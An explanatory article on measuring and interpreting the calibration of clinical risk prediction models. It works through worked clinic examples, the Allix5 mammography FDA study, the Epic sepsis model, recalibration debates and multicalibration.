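The *integrated calibration index* (ICI) uses the smooth curve instead of bins. It is the average distance between each patient's prediction and the curve. Here a flexible curve passes through all three points, so the ICI equals the ECE. On real data the two usually differ slightly (0.094 and 0.091 for ADNEX). The ICI depends on the choice of smoother, just as the ECE depends on the choice of bins. For example, a smoother that could only fit a straight line in log-odds would give an ICI of 0 in Clinic C.

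The *Brier score* is the average of (p − Y)². In Clinic C, the 100 patients with a prediction of 20% contribute 30 × 0.8² + 70 × 0.2² = 22 to the sum. Those with a prediction of 50% contribute 25 and those with 80% contribute 10, so the score is 57/300 = 0.19.

Clinics C and D have the same O:E, calibration-in-the-large, slope, Brier score and AUC. From these five measures alone, a reader could not tell a clinic where 50% of patients with a predicted risk of 50% have the event from a clinic where only 30% of them do.

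### Bins, and two meanings of calibration error

The ECE separates Clinics C and D only with enough bins. If the 20% and 50% patients share a bin, Clinic C's ECE falls from 0.133 to 0.067. With a single bin, it is 0 because the overestimates and underestimates cancel out.

Using more bins creates the opposite problem, because each bin holds fewer patients. Even a perfectly calibrated model has some gap in each bin by chance, and the ECE counts every gap as an error. If the true risk is 20%, the expected gap is about 0.03 in a bin of 100 patients and about 0.10 in a bin of 10. After Van Calster and colleagues recalibrated ADNEX, its ECE was 0.017, with a 95% interval from 0.019 to 0.050. The estimate lies below the interval, presumably because the interval came from repeatedly resampling the patients, which adds noise and so raises the ECE.

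*Classifier Calibration at Scale* (2026) describes the expected calibration error (ECE) as severely affected by the binning scheme, and *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (2026) adds that binning can miss some forms of miscalibration. The problem isn't always serious. In clinical data, *An Empirical Analysis of Calibration and Selective Prediction* (2026) found that changing the number of bins moved the ECE only moderately. But a difference of 0.01 between two models means little unless both studies used the same bins and similar numbers of patients. *V-ECE* (2026) proposes replacing the bins with a fitted recalibration function, although the quality of the estimate then depends on how well the function identifies which predictions are too high and which are too low.

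Much of machine learning uses the name ECE for a different measure, the gap between *confidence* and *accuracy*, where confidence is the probability of whichever answer the model favours. A prediction of 20% disease counts as 80% confidence in "no disease" and goes in the same bin as a prediction of 80% disease. In Clinic C, "no disease" is right for 70% of the first group and "disease" is right for 90% of the second. Together they are right 80% of the time, which matches the 80% confidence, so the errors cancel. The clinic's ECE by this definition is 0.067, half the value obtained by counting events. *An Explainable and Fair AI Tool for PCOS Risk Assessment* (2025), a medical paper on polycystic ovary syndrome, also gives the accuracy-based formula. Checking whether a predicted risk of 20% means 20 in 100 patients requires the version that counts events.

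### What the Brier score mixes together

Like cross-entropy, the Brier score is the sum of a calibration error and a refinement error, so a lower score does not necessarily indicate better calibration. The same paper on polycystic ovary syndrome states that it does, a common reading that is wrong often enough to matter. The two errors are 0.02 and 0.17 in Clinic C, and 0 and 0.19 in Clinic D. The total scores are equal because Clinic C's groups are purer (90 of the 100 patients in its top group are ill), which offsets its miscalibrated probabilities. Clinic A has a lower Brier score than Clinic B despite its larger ECE.

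The Brier score also shrinks as the disease gets rarer. If 1% of patients have it, a program that predicts a 1% risk for everyone scores 0.0099, which looks much better than Clinic D's 0.19. The score therefore needs to be compared with the score from predicting the prevalence for everyone. *Cite What You Explore* (2026), a study of language models that predict eight diseases, found that the models' raw Brier scores were worse than this reference on both datasets. Recalibration lowered both the Brier score and the ICI.

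### The Hosmer–Lemeshow test

Many medical papers report a p-value from the Hosmer–Lemeshow test instead of, or as well as, a measure of calibration. The test bins the patients and adds up, over the bins,

(observed − expected)² ÷ (n × p × (1 − p))

where n is the number of patients in the bin and p their average prediction. It then asks how often a perfectly calibrated model would produce a total at least that large.

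In Clinic C the total is 6.25 + 16 + 6.25 = 28.5, and the p-value is about 0.000003. If the clinic had tested 30 patients instead of 300, with 3, 3 and 9 cases in groups of ten, the rates would be the same, but the total would fall to 2.85 and the p-value would rise to 0.42. A paper might then report "no evidence of miscalibration" for a model that predicts 50% for patients whose risk is 30%.

In a very large study, the test can instead flag differences too small to matter to a doctor. Suppose a model's predictions of 50% and 80% match the observed rates exactly, but the observed rate is 20.5% where it predicted 20%. With 100,000 patients in each of the three groups, the p-value is about 0.001. The result also changes with the number of groups, and the p-value doesn't show the direction or size of the error. Van Calster and colleagues advised against the test in 2019, and the 2025 guidance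 calls it outdated.

### Errors near the decision threshold

In most screening programmes, a measure averaged over all patients mainly reflects those at low risk, because they are the most common. The decision threshold, above which doctors treat or test further, often lies among the few patients at higher risk.

In a hypothetical group of 10,000 people, a model gives 9,500 a risk of 1%, and 125 of these (1.3%) have the disease. It gives the other 500 a risk of 12%, and 30 of them (6%) have it. The O:E is exactly 1 and the ECE is 0.006. Both look excellent, yet if the treatment threshold is 10%, the model puts all 500 people in the second group above it when their observed risk is below it. The slope of 0.60 would indicate a problem, but in Clinic C the slope was perfect despite the error in the middle.

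One response is to report the maximum calibration error, the largest gap in any bin, which is 0.06 in this example. The textbook *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026) suggests it for uses where large errors have serious consequences. The measure is even more sensitive to chance than the ECE, because the bin with the largest gap is often just the one with the fewest patients. In their June 2026 editorial *Why almost all ML models for medicine are wrong*, Cabitza, Jurman and colleagues ask researchers to check calibration locally, around the thresholds that doctors use.

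Flores, Smith and colleagues (2025) go further in *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities*, pointing out that decisions at a single fixed threshold are right as long as patients whose predicted risk is above the threshold have a true risk above it, and those predicted to be below it have a true risk below it, even if every number is otherwise wrong. This is enough for a program that only flags patients, but not for one that displays the number, because patients and doctors will read it and may have different thresholds.

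Poor calibration can greatly change how many people are selected for treatment. The 2019 paper by Van Calster and colleagues describes a comparison of two British models for the ten-year risk of heart disease and stroke in 2 million patients. Their AUCs were almost the same, 0.771 for QRISK2 and 0.776 for a version of the Framingham score. QRISK2 was well calibrated, but the Framingham version overestimated risk despite its slightly better AUC. With treatment starting at a predicted risk of 20%, QRISK2 would have selected 110 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74, and the Framingham version 206, nearly twice as many.

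### How many events a study needs

The precision of a calibration study depends mainly on the number of events, and much less on the number of patients. For a rare disease, the 95% margin of error on the O:E ratio is roughly 2 divided by the square root of the number of events. That is 40% with 25 events, 20% with 100 and 10% with 400.

Estimating a calibration curve takes more data than estimating an average. Early recommendations were for at least 100 to 200 events, and the 2019 paper repeats a suggested minimum of 200 patients with the event and 200 without. If 7.9% of patients have the condition, as in the study of Anumana's ECG software, 200 events means about 2,500 patients. At a prevalence of 1%, it means 20,000. Statisticians now have formulas to calculate the sample size needed for a particular model and population. These are better than any fixed rule because the events also have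 to occur in the part of the curve near the treatment threshold. Two hundred events among patients with predictions above 50% would provide little information about calibration at a threshold of 5%.

Many studies fall short of this. The test of GPT-5.5 on brain haemorrhage, for example, included 60 patients with the complication. According to the 2019 paper, it is defensible in small datasets to report only the intercept and slope, which need fewer patients. Errors like Clinic C's will then go unnoticed.

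### When follow-up is cut short

When a model predicts a future event, the observed rate itself can be wrong, because some patients drop out before anyone knows their outcome.

Take 1,000 women for whom a model predicts a two-year cancer risk of 4%. In the first year 20 of them develop cancer. Then 480 of the remaining 980 move away. Of the 500 who stay, 10 develop cancer in the second year. There are three ways to calculate the observed rate:

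- Counting the women who left as healthy gives 30/1,000, or 3.0%. The model seems to overestimate risk, with an O:E of 0.75.
- Leaving them out gives 30/520, or 5.8%. The model now seems to underestimate risk, with an O:E of about 1.44. The error arises because women who had cancer in the first year stay in the count, while many who had a healthy first year don't.
- Dividing each year's cancers by the women still under observation gives 2% in both years, and 1 − 0.98 × 0.98 = 4.0%. The model was right.

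The last calculation is the idea behind the Kaplan–Meier method, which is standard for such data. It assumes that the women who left had the same risk as those who stayed. If they left because they felt ill, the corrected rate is too low. Deaths from other causes need to be handled separately, because a woman who has died can't develop cancer later. Counting her as if she had moved away makes the observed rate too high, and in elderly patients the difference can be large.

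Censoring also makes the estimate less certain. In an example from the CRAN manual, a model with about five years of follow-up has an O:E of 1.04, with a 95% interval from 0.93 to 1.17. A reader can conclude little more than that the average prediction is roughly right.

### The 2025 guidance

In *Evaluation of performance measures in predictive artificial intelligence models* (*The Lancet Digital Health*, December 2025), Van Calster and colleagues assessed 32 measures against two criteria. A measure should be proper, meaning that no wrong set of probabilities can be expected to score better than the true ones. It should also either describe statistical performance alone or correctly weigh the consequences of wrong decisions. Seventeen measures met both criteria, 14 met one, and the F1 score met neither.

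The preprint of the guidance sorts the measures and plots as follows.

| Aspect | Recommended | Optional | Inadvisable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination | AUC | ROC and precision–recall curves | Partial AUC, area under the precision–recall curve |
| Calibration | Calibration plot, preferably smoothed | O:E, intercept, slope, ECE, ICI and a squared version of the ICI | |
| Overall | Plot of predictions for patients with and without the event | Brier score, log loss (cross-entropy), R² measures | Discrimination slope, mean absolute error |
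| Classification at a threshold | | Sensitivity with specificity, positive with negative predictive value | Accuracy, balanced accuracy, Youden index, diagnostic odds ratio, kappa, F1, Matthews correlation |
| Usefulness for decisions | Net benefit or expected cost | | |

None of the single-number calibration measures made the recommended list, because each conceals where the errors lie and most conceal their direction.

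Mean absolute error is an improper measure because it can favor a wrong probability over the true one. Suppose 20% of a group of patients have a disease. Predicting 20% for every patient gives a mean absolute error of 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.32. Predicting 0% for every patient gives a lower error, 0.20, even though it implies that no one is at risk.

Accuracy can mislead in a similar way. Recalibration improved ADNEX's probabilities, bringing its O:E from 1.23 to 1.00 and its Brier score from 0.133 to 0.118. But at the usual threshold of 10%, its accuracy fell from 79% to 69%. Because its risks were no longer too low, the model flagged more women, so it missed fewer cancers (sensitivity rose from 95% to 98%) but raised more false alarms (specificity fell from 64% to 42%). Accuracy weights these two errors equally, whereas a threshold of 10% implies that missing a cancer is nine times as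 bad as an unnecessary operation.

### Where others disagree

The preprint classifies the ECE as *strictly* proper, which it defines as meaning that only the true probabilities achieve the best value. This classification is hard to defend. If Clinic D gave all 300 patients a prediction of 50%, the ECE would still be 0, although the predictions would be useless for telling patients apart. Flores, Smith and colleagues cite earlier critiques that the ECE is not a proper scoring rule at all. The error has little effect on the guidance, which does not include the ECE among its recommended measures.

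A more substantial disagreement concerns the Brier score and log loss. In *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*, Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025) argue that machine-learning researchers should use both much more. They wrote before the final guidance appeared, so they were not replying to it. Their case rests on the mathematical result that the Brier score equals the average harm from a model's wrong decisions over all thresholds from 0 to 1, weighted equally. Log loss is the same kind of average, with more weight on thresholds close to 0 and 1. They argue that when nobody knows the threshold in advance, such an average is a better guide than performance at one arbitrary threshold.

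Medical statisticians had already objected that most of those thresholds are absurd. No surgeon, for example, would wait for a 90% probability of cancer before operating. Flores, Schiff and colleagues accept the objection and propose averaging only over a plausible range, such as 5% to 20%.

The two camps disagree less than it seems, because the guidance also describes the Brier score as convenient for choosing between models, the task that most concerns machine-learning researchers. But in both the ordinary and the restricted Brier score, good refinement can offset bad calibration, so a calibration plot is still needed to check whether a printed 20% means 20 in 100.

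*Standardised Transparent Orthopaedic Reporting and Modelling for AI (STORM‐AI)*, a 2026 reporting guideline, directly contradicts the guidance by calling the F1 score and the Matthews correlation coefficient particularly important when one outcome is much rarer than the other. Cabitza and colleagues criticise both measures because they change with the prevalence. The guidance has the better argument, because the F1 score ignores patients whom the model correctly identifies as not needing treatment, and sparing people needless operations is a major aim in medicine. The review *Agentic AI in medicine* (2026) still accepts the ECE but recommends reporting it with a reliability diagram.

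### How often studies report calibration

Researchers have long neglected calibration when validating models. In 2019, Van Calster and colleagues cited several systematic reviews that found researchers assessed it far less often than discrimination. The guidance makes the same criticism six years later but gives no percentage.

In the nearest recent count, Flores, Schiff and colleagues used a language model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, to go through 2,610 papers from three machine-learning conferences held in 2024, including CHIL, which is devoted to health. Fewer than 15% of the papers used the Brier score and fewer than 5% used log loss. At CHIL the most common measure was the AUC, which covers only ranking. These figures don't translate directly into a rate for medical journals, and they cover overall scores, not calibration plots. But they suggest that a doctor who looks up the study behind a percentage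 will often find good evidence that the model ranks patients well and no evidence that the percentage is right. *Machine learning-based prediction model for postpartum stress urinary incontinence risk*, a systematic review of models for bladder leakage after childbirth, recommends that future studies routinely report calibration curves, intercepts and slopes.

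## The same model in different populations

A calibration plot describes only the patients in the study that produced it. In Clinic D, the prediction of 50% was right on average only because half of the patients who received it were over 70 and half were younger. The disease rate was 70% in the older group and 30% in the younger group. Suppose another clinic uses the same model, and 80 of its 100 patients with a prediction of 50% are over 70. If the rate in each age group is the same as in Clinic D, 62 of the 100 will have the disease, so the prediction is 12 percentage points too low on average.

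Calibration therefore depends on both the model and the population. *Robustifying and Selecting Cohort-Appropriate Prognostic Models under Distributional Shifts* (2026) compares prognostic models across several groups of patients and likewise concludes that calibration depends strongly on how well the patients used to develop a model match those it is later applied to. In FDA's file on Allix5, the mammogram model, for example, leaving out 0.6% of the examinations was enough to make the highest predictions poorly calibrated.

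### The Allix5 study

Clairity tested the software on 77,511 screening mammograms from 44,112 patients at five sites in Georgia, Texas and California, none of which had supplied training data. According to FDA's summary, which Innolitics' *Allix5* (2025) reproduces, biopsies confirmed cancer within five years of 1,723 of the mammograms. Many other patients had no examination at five years, and even a biopsy shows only that a cancer began after the last clear mammogram. Clairity therefore estimated cancer rates with the Turnbull method, an extension of Kaplan–Meier for events known only to have happened between two dates.

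The AUC was 0.70 (95% interval 0.69 to 0.72), above a goal of 0.64 based on traditional risk models. To check calibration, the statisticians sorted the mammograms into tenths by predicted risk and combined the errors of the ten groups into one statistic, much as the Hosmer–Lemeshow test does. That test's null hypothesis is that the model is perfectly calibrated. Theirs was that the errors were as large as a tolerance fixed in advance, and they took a p-value below 0.025 as evidence that the errors were smaller, on average across the ten groups. This makes the test harder for the manufacturer to pass with a small study.

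Allix5 passed in the whole population (p < 0.0001). The statisticians then removed 439 examinations with "current cancer", meaning that the radiologist had not cleared the mammogram and a biopsy found cancer within 90 days. The software passed again, but with a higher p-value (p = 0.017). The table shows five of the ten groups.

| Tenth, by predicted risk | Predicted, all | Observed, all | Predicted, without current cancers | Observed, without current cancers |
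|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 0.91% | 0.67% | 0.91% | 0.64% |
| Fifth | 1.99% | 2.54% | 1.99% | 2.34% |
| Eighth | 3.63% | 4.31% | 3.61% | 3.75% |
| Ninth | 4.48% | 4.94% | 4.45% | 4.24% |
| Highest | 9.05% | 9.19% | 8.65% | 5.73% |

The highest predictions were almost exactly right when all examinations were included. Without the 439 examinations with current cancers, they were 2.92 percentage points too high (95% interval 2.29 to 3.55), a difference that chance does not plausibly explain. The size of this change implies that roughly 270 of the 439 were in the top tenth of predictions. The software evidently gives high scores to mammograms that already show a tumour, and including them made its highest predictions look accurate.

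The columns that apply to a patient depend on when somebody reads the score, which should be after the radiologist has finished reading the mammogram. A woman with a suspicious image needs further tests whatever her five-year risk. The score matters mainly to women who turn out not to have cancer now, so the right-hand columns are the relevant ones. FDA gave much the same reason for wanting separate results for this group. Women in the top tenth with clear mammograms would see an average risk of almost 9%, although fewer than 6% of them develop cancer. The model also ranked women in this group less accurately, with an AUC of 0.66.

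Allix5 could pass the second test because the statistic averages over all ten groups, and the other nine were within 0.35 points. For the top group, FDA required a caution about scores above 5%, particularly those above 10%. It argued that the error may have little effect on care, since guidelines recommend extra screening at risks well below 5%. That argument is reasonable for choosing screening, but it doesn't help a woman who takes the printed number literally.

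### "Not shown" and "shown to be wrong"

The FDA also wants calibration results for subgroups. In the whole study population, four subgroups did not meet the 0.025 criterion. The last column of the table shows the result of treating the published statistics as an ordinary test of perfect calibration.

| Subgroup | Mammograms | Followed by cancer | p, errors within tolerance | p, perfect calibration |
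|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast implants | 1,738 | 21 | 0.12 | 0.86 |
| Asian patients | 5,735 | 100 | 0.18 | 0.20 |
| Under 50 | 20,156 | 249 | 0.050 | 0.006 |
| 65 and over | 22,045 | 749 | 0.52 | 0.000001 |

A high p-value in the fourth column means only that the data could not rule out errors as large as the tolerance. The FDA offers three possible reasons: chance, because many tests were run; too little data; or a device that really works less well in that group.

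The last column helps to tell these apart. Patients with implants show no sign of miscalibration, but with only 21 cancers there was little chance of detecting any. Lack of data is an unlikely explanation for patients aged 65 and over, because this age group had the most cancers and its predictions clearly differed from the observed rates. The statistic doesn't show in which direction they differed, or whether the difference would matter to a doctor. The under-50s are harder to judge. Their test statistic was 24.66, almost identical to the 24.81 for Black patients, for whom the model passed with a p-value of 0.011. But 706 of the Black patients' mammograms were followed by cancer, compared with 249 among the under-50s, so there was enough data to rule out tolerance-sized errors for Black patients but not quite enough for the under-50s.

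Calibration across patient groups is worse when the current cancers are excluded. Only White patients and patients examined on the Selenia Dimensions, one of the two types of mammography machine, met the criterion. Black and Hispanic patients did not, nor did any of the three age groups. The evidence of calibration for the women most likely to act on the model's estimate is therefore mostly an overall average.

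### What changes from one place to another

Researchers use the term *dataset shift* for a difference between the data used to develop a model and the patients it is later used on. When the difference builds up over time, they usually call it *drift*.

A change in prevalence is the easiest difference between populations to correct. *ARMD-Predict* (2026) describes models that predict antibiotic resistance before the laboratory has grown the bacteria. A hospital can enter its own resistance rate, and the software adjusts the odds in the same way as for a model trained on rebalanced data. If the resistance rate was 20% in the training data and is 10% locally, a prediction of 30% becomes 16%. The correction assumes that resistant infections look the same at both hospitals and differ only in how common they are.

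Differences in case mix, the kinds of patients a clinic sees, often break that assumption. *Against reflexive recalibration* (Swaminathan, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) collects published cases in which researchers tried to explain miscalibration. One model for atrial fibrillation (an irregular heartbeat), developed in a community population, underestimated risk among stroke patients at an academic hospital. Another model, for death after a heart attack, was developed on clinical trial participants, who tend to be younger and have fewer other illnesses, and it underestimated deaths in the general community.

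Equipment matters most for models that read images or signals. Clairity applied realistic changes in position and image appearance to the mammograms of 102 patients, and the predicted risk changed by 0.8 percentage points on average, with a median of 0.2. The company's monitoring plan covers hardware and software changes in the compatible machines and statistics from individual sites that could reveal drift.

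The same recorded fact can mean different things in different datasets. Researchers running a prostate cancer trial asked every participant about family history and recorded every case, including a mild cancer in an elderly uncle. In ordinary practice, doctors may note only the striking cases, such as a brother who died young. If so, a recorded family history indicates a higher risk in the clinic than in the trial, and a model built on the trial gives it too little weight. The prostate model probably also underestimated risk because urologists had moved from six tissue samples per biopsy to twelve, and pathologists had begun to grade more tumours as serious.

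Differences in treatment can also make a model overestimate risk. A model for delirium in intensive care overestimated risk in a multinational study. Swaminathan and colleagues link this to different sedation and admission policies. A model for heart disease and diabetes-like conditions, built on data from 1989 to 2005, overestimated risk in Australians followed from 2004 to 2012, when more people were taking statins and blood-pressure drugs. The two datasets also defined cardiovascular disease differently, so treatment may not explain all of the overestimate.

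### A diabetes model moves to a telephone survey

Several of these causes usually act at once. In *Comprehensive Evaluation of Machine Learning for Type 2 Diabetes Risk Prediction*, Pall, Yadav and colleagues (2026) trained a model on 15,685 participants in NHANES, an American survey that includes physical examinations and blood tests. The model used boosted decision trees and eight facts about each person, such as age, weight and smoking. They then tested it on 1,285,783 people from BRFSS, a telephone survey.

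In the telephone survey, 13.3% of people had diabetes, compared with 18.5% in the training data, and the model's AUC fell from 0.794 to 0.717. The model could still rank people to some extent, but among the tenth with the highest predictions, all above 50%, only 40% to 45% had diabetes. Its Brier score was 0.123, worse than the 0.115 it would have scored by predicting 13.3% for everyone.

The gap between predicted and recorded diabetes in the second survey may not be due only to a lower rate of the disease. Pall and colleagues used class weighting during training, which raises scores in any population. The two surveys also measured diabetes differently. NHANES counts people whose blood tests show the disease, while BRFSS, the telephone survey, counts only those who report a diagnosis. A prediction of 60% for someone with undiagnosed diabetes therefore looks like an error in BRFSS but may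 not be one.

The predictors had also changed. About 25% of people in the first survey counted as physically active and 76% in the second, probably because the surveys measured activity differently. The model assigns lower risk to active people, so this would have lowered the predictions and hidden part of the overestimate. Pall and colleagues recommend recalibration before clinical use. Refitting to the telephone data would make the predicted and observed rates match, but the predictions would then be probabilities of reporting diabetes rather than having it.

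### The Epic Sepsis Model

The best-known case of a model performing worse outside its developer's tests is the sepsis model that Epic Systems, a hospital record software company, released in 2018. Hundreds of American hospitals adopted it. Epic reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83, but the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* reports an AUC of 0.63 on close to 40,000 of the university's hospitalisations. The model raised an alert for nearly one patient in five, and only 12% of those patients had sepsis during the rest of their stay.

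Part of the gap came from different definitions of sepsis. Epic had trained the model to predict sepsis at the moment clinicians recognised it, but clinicians miss some cases and notice others late. The Michigan researchers used a definition closer to that of Medicare and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), and ignored scores produced after a clinician had intervened.

Other hospitals got very different results. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites AUCs from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a later study in which the model did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic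 Clinical Decision Support* pooled the evidence on Epic's prediction tools, and according to TechTarget, the pooled AUC for the sepsis model was 0.65.

In 2022, Epic released a second version of its sepsis model, which each hospital can tune on its own records. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital encounters in four health systems, all of which had tuned it locally. The new version had a higher AUC than the old one in every system (0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84), but the same score still corresponded to different risks of sepsis in different systems.

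| Health system | Encounters with sepsis | AUC | Score that catches 60% of cases | Share of flagged patients with sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 5.9% | 0.82 | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon | 7.1% | 0.85 | 29 | 26% |
| Emory | 3.7% | 0.90 | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 2.2% | 0.92 | 35 | 20% |

At these cut-offs, a score of 30 would trigger an alert in Michigan and Oregon but not at the other two sites. Wong and colleagues think the model is better at recognising infections patients already have on arrival than those that begin in hospital, which are more common at large referral centres. They also had to exclude some sepsis cases, about 30% in Michigan, because the patients met the criteria in their first hour, before a blood count was ready and the software had a usable score.

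Testing a model that is already in use raises a subtler problem. This study counted a case as sepsis only if a doctor ordered a culture and antibiotics, and an alert can prompt a doctor to order both. The alerts could therefore help produce the cases counted as correct predictions. Wong and colleagues found no rise in sepsis rates after the switch, which suggests that the effect was small, although all four systems had already been using alerts from the older model.

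Boston's Mass General Brigham avoided the problem by running the second version silently. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) trained this version on about 250,000 local encounters and tested it on 198,494 later ones. They state that a score of 60 did not mean a 60% risk. Whatever the cut-off, no more than half of the flagged patients had sepsis.

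The calibration error was 0.05 when only 2.9% of encounters involved sepsis, so the average error was larger than the average risk. This is probably partly because Dutta and colleagues judged each stay by its highest score, and the highest of many readings tends to be too high. The sepsis rate also depended on which of three definitions was used, so one score can't be the right probability for all of them. The rate was 2.9% under the Sepsis-3 definition, which researchers prefer, 2.0% under the CDC's surveillance definition, and 1.2% under the definition that Medicare uses for quality reporting.

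By August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the second version, while more than 100 organisations still used the first.

### Recalibrate at once, or find the cause first?

Many methodologists recommend recalibrating a model whenever it is miscalibrated in a new place. Recalibration takes little effort, keeps the original model's ranking of patients, and often works, as it did for the heart model of Ozek and colleagues. *Assessing calibration and bias of a deployed machine learning malnutrition prediction model* reports that refitting the intercept and slope at the Mount Sinai hospitals in New York improved calibration overall and across patient subgroups, and generally worked better than shifting the intercept alone.

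Swaminathan and colleagues object to recalibrating a model mathematically without considering why it was wrong. They imagine a model for cancer recurrence from Hospital A that is miscalibrated at Hospital B because the two hospitals' pathologists examine tissue differently. If Hospital B's approach is the unusual one, the recalibrated model will be worse than the original almost everywhere else. If Hospital B is about to adopt Hospital A's approach, the recalibrated model will soon be worse even at Hospital B.

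They also doubt that anyone can define "local", since patients in London may have more in common with those in Paris than with those in North East England. Going hospital by hospital is hardly feasible either, because about 5,000 American hospitals have an intensive care unit and many of these units have fewer than five beds. A unit with a sepsis rate of 7% would need almost 2,900 patients to collect 200 cases.

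*A Statistical Framework for Data-Driven Discovery of Differential Performance* (2026) points out that if doctors treat patients because of a high predicted risk, a model that is right about untreated patients will seem to overestimate risk. Recalibrating the model to correct this can be dangerous. Suppose 100 patients each have a predicted risk of 20% without treatment, their doctors treat all of them, and the treatment halves the risk, so ten have the event. If a hospital recalibrates the model on these figures, the model will show a risk of 10% for the next such patient. Her doctor may then decide not to treat her, although her risk without treatment is 20%.

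Swaminathan and colleagues do not oppose recalibration, and they accept that a partial explanation of the error may have to be enough. Their argument for explaining the error before recalibrating is convincing, but hospitals could use it as an excuse to leave a wrong percentage on the screen for years. A hospital can check fairly quickly whether it defines and records the event as the developers did, and whether its staff have been treating patients based on the score. If neither explains the error, refitting is probably better than waiting. If treatment does explain it, refitting on the treated patients is the wrong fix. Training on local data does not guarantee good calibration either, since Dutta and colleagues found relatively poor calibration in a model that their own hospitals had trained.

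### Calibration within subgroups

A model's predicted risks can be accurate on average across a hospital but inaccurate for many of its patients. *Prediction performance and fairness heterogeneity in cardiovascular risk models* examined two heart risk scores in three datasets covering millions of people. Calibration was consistently worse for the youngest and oldest people and for those with certain existing conditions, such as heart failure.

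Checking calibration separately in each group can leave few events to judge it by. In *Same Hospital, Different Outcome*, a study of stroke patients in northern Israel, a model predicted 25.4 deaths among Jewish patients, and 31 died. Among Arab patients it predicted 15.6, and 10 died. The observed-to-expected ratios were 1.22 (95% interval 0.86 to 1.73) and 0.64 (0.35 to 1.19). Both intervals include 1, so either group's predictions could be right on average. A direct comparison gave a p-value of 0.048, which is at best suggestive evidence that the groups differ.

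Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2017), in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses*, showed that checking a few large groups is also too weak, because a model can pass by giving every member of a group the group's average risk. At the other extreme, calibration in every possible subgroup is as unattainable as strong calibration. Their compromise, *multicalibration*, starts with a chosen collection of groups, which may overlap. For every group S in the collection and every predicted value v, it requires

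|v − average true risk of the members of S with prediction v| ≤ α

where α is a small tolerance, such as one percentage point. (The formal definition allows exceptions for a small fraction of each group.) The collection can be very large. With 20 yes-or-no facts about each patient, there are 77,520 groups that a combination of four facts can define, about as many as there were mammograms in the Allix5 study.

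To achieve this, an algorithm finds a group and a prediction level where the error exceeds α and shifts those patients' predictions towards the observed rate. It then searches again, because a correction for older patients may increase the error for women. Each correction brings the predictions as a whole closer to the true risks, so the process eventually stops. In Clinic D, it would replace the prediction of 50% with about 70% for the older patients and 30% for the younger ones.

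In *Intersectional and Marginal Debiasing in Prediction Models for Emergency Admissions*, Lett, Shahbandegan and colleagues (2025) tried the method on models that predict which emergency patients a hospital will admit. They used 160,016 visits to one Boston hospital and 22,222 to a children's hospital. Correcting for combinations of race, ethnicity and gender reduced the average calibration error within these groups from 0.083 to 0.065 at the first hospital and from 0.111 to 0.080 at the second. The AUC hardly changed. Correcting for each characteristic separately helped less, reducing the error to 0.074 and 0.086.

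The gains are real but modest. Lett and colleagues had set α at 0.01, and the errors in new patients were still at least six times that. Some of the remaining error is surely noise from small groups. The children's hospital recorded only 28 visits by American Indian or Alaska Native patients, and half the data went into training, so there was almost nothing to learn a correction from for these patients. *Bias Mitigation Across the Healthcare Artificial Intelligence Lifecycle* summarises an earlier project that recalibrated two established risk scores in more than a million people each and required at least 5,000 people per subgroup. By that rule, the Allix5 study would have been too small to support any conclusions about patients with implants.

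*Clustered Calibration* (2025) notes that multicalibration can overlook any group that nobody named in advance. Setting data aside for a separate correction step also isn't always worthwhile. *Augmented Feature Boosting for Multicalibration* (2026) cites tests in which ordinary methods such as isotonic regression produced better multicalibration than this extra step did.

Calibration within groups also conflicts with another common idea of fairness, that healthy people should receive similar predictions whatever group they belong to. If 8% of one group and 2% of another have a disease, and nothing else is known about anyone, the calibrated predictions are 8% and 2%. Healthy members of the first group therefore receive predictions four times as high as healthy members of the second. No adjustment can satisfy both requirements while the rates differ, except in trivial cases such as perfect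 prediction. Calibration is the more important requirement when people will read the percentage as a risk.

Multicalibration can also help when a model is used in a different population. Once Clinic D's older and younger patients have separate predictions of 70% and 30%, those predictions are also correct at the clinic with 80 older patients, because only the mix of ages has changed. Multicalibration by age doesn't protect against changes in the risk within each age group, which can occur if the second clinic treats people earlier or counts cases differently.

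## From a group's frequency to one patient's risk

Suppose a hospital has tested a model on its own patients and found it well calibrated. The model gives a woman a 20% risk of some disease, and her doctor reasons like this:

1. The model is calibrated for patients at this hospital.
2. The model gives this patient 20%.
3. So this patient's risk is 20%.

Line 1 is a claim about groups, and a large enough study can support it. Line 2 seems to be just a reading from a screen, but a retrained copy of the same model might have given her a different number. Line 3 follows from the other two only if we also assume that nothing else about the woman sets her apart from the other patients who got 20%.

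### Two calibrated models, one patient

In a hypothetical group of 1,000 people, half have a family history of a disease. Of the 500 with a family history, 100 have the disease (20%). Of the 500 without one, 20 have it (4%). One model ignores family history and gives everyone a 12% probability of having the disease. It is perfectly calibrated, because 120 of the 1,000 people have the disease. Another model gives 20% to people with a family history and 4% to the rest, and it is perfectly calibrated too. A calibration plot would show no error for either model, even though a woman with a family history gets 12% from the first and 20% from the second.

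The model that uses family history is better by other measures. Its AUC is 0.69, against 0.50 for the model that gives everyone the same number, and its Brier score is 0.099 against 0.106. It is tempting to conclude that 20% is the woman's real risk and 12% only an average. But 20% is an average as well. Suppose a blood test also helps to predict the disease:

| | Abnormal blood test | Normal blood test | All |
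|---|---|---|---|
| Family history | 75 of 250 (30%) | 25 of 250 (10%) | 100 of 500 (20%) |
| No family history | 15 of 250 (6%) | 5 of 250 (2%) | 20 of 500 (4%) |
| All | 90 of 500 (18%) | 30 of 500 (6%) | 120 of 1,000 (12%) |

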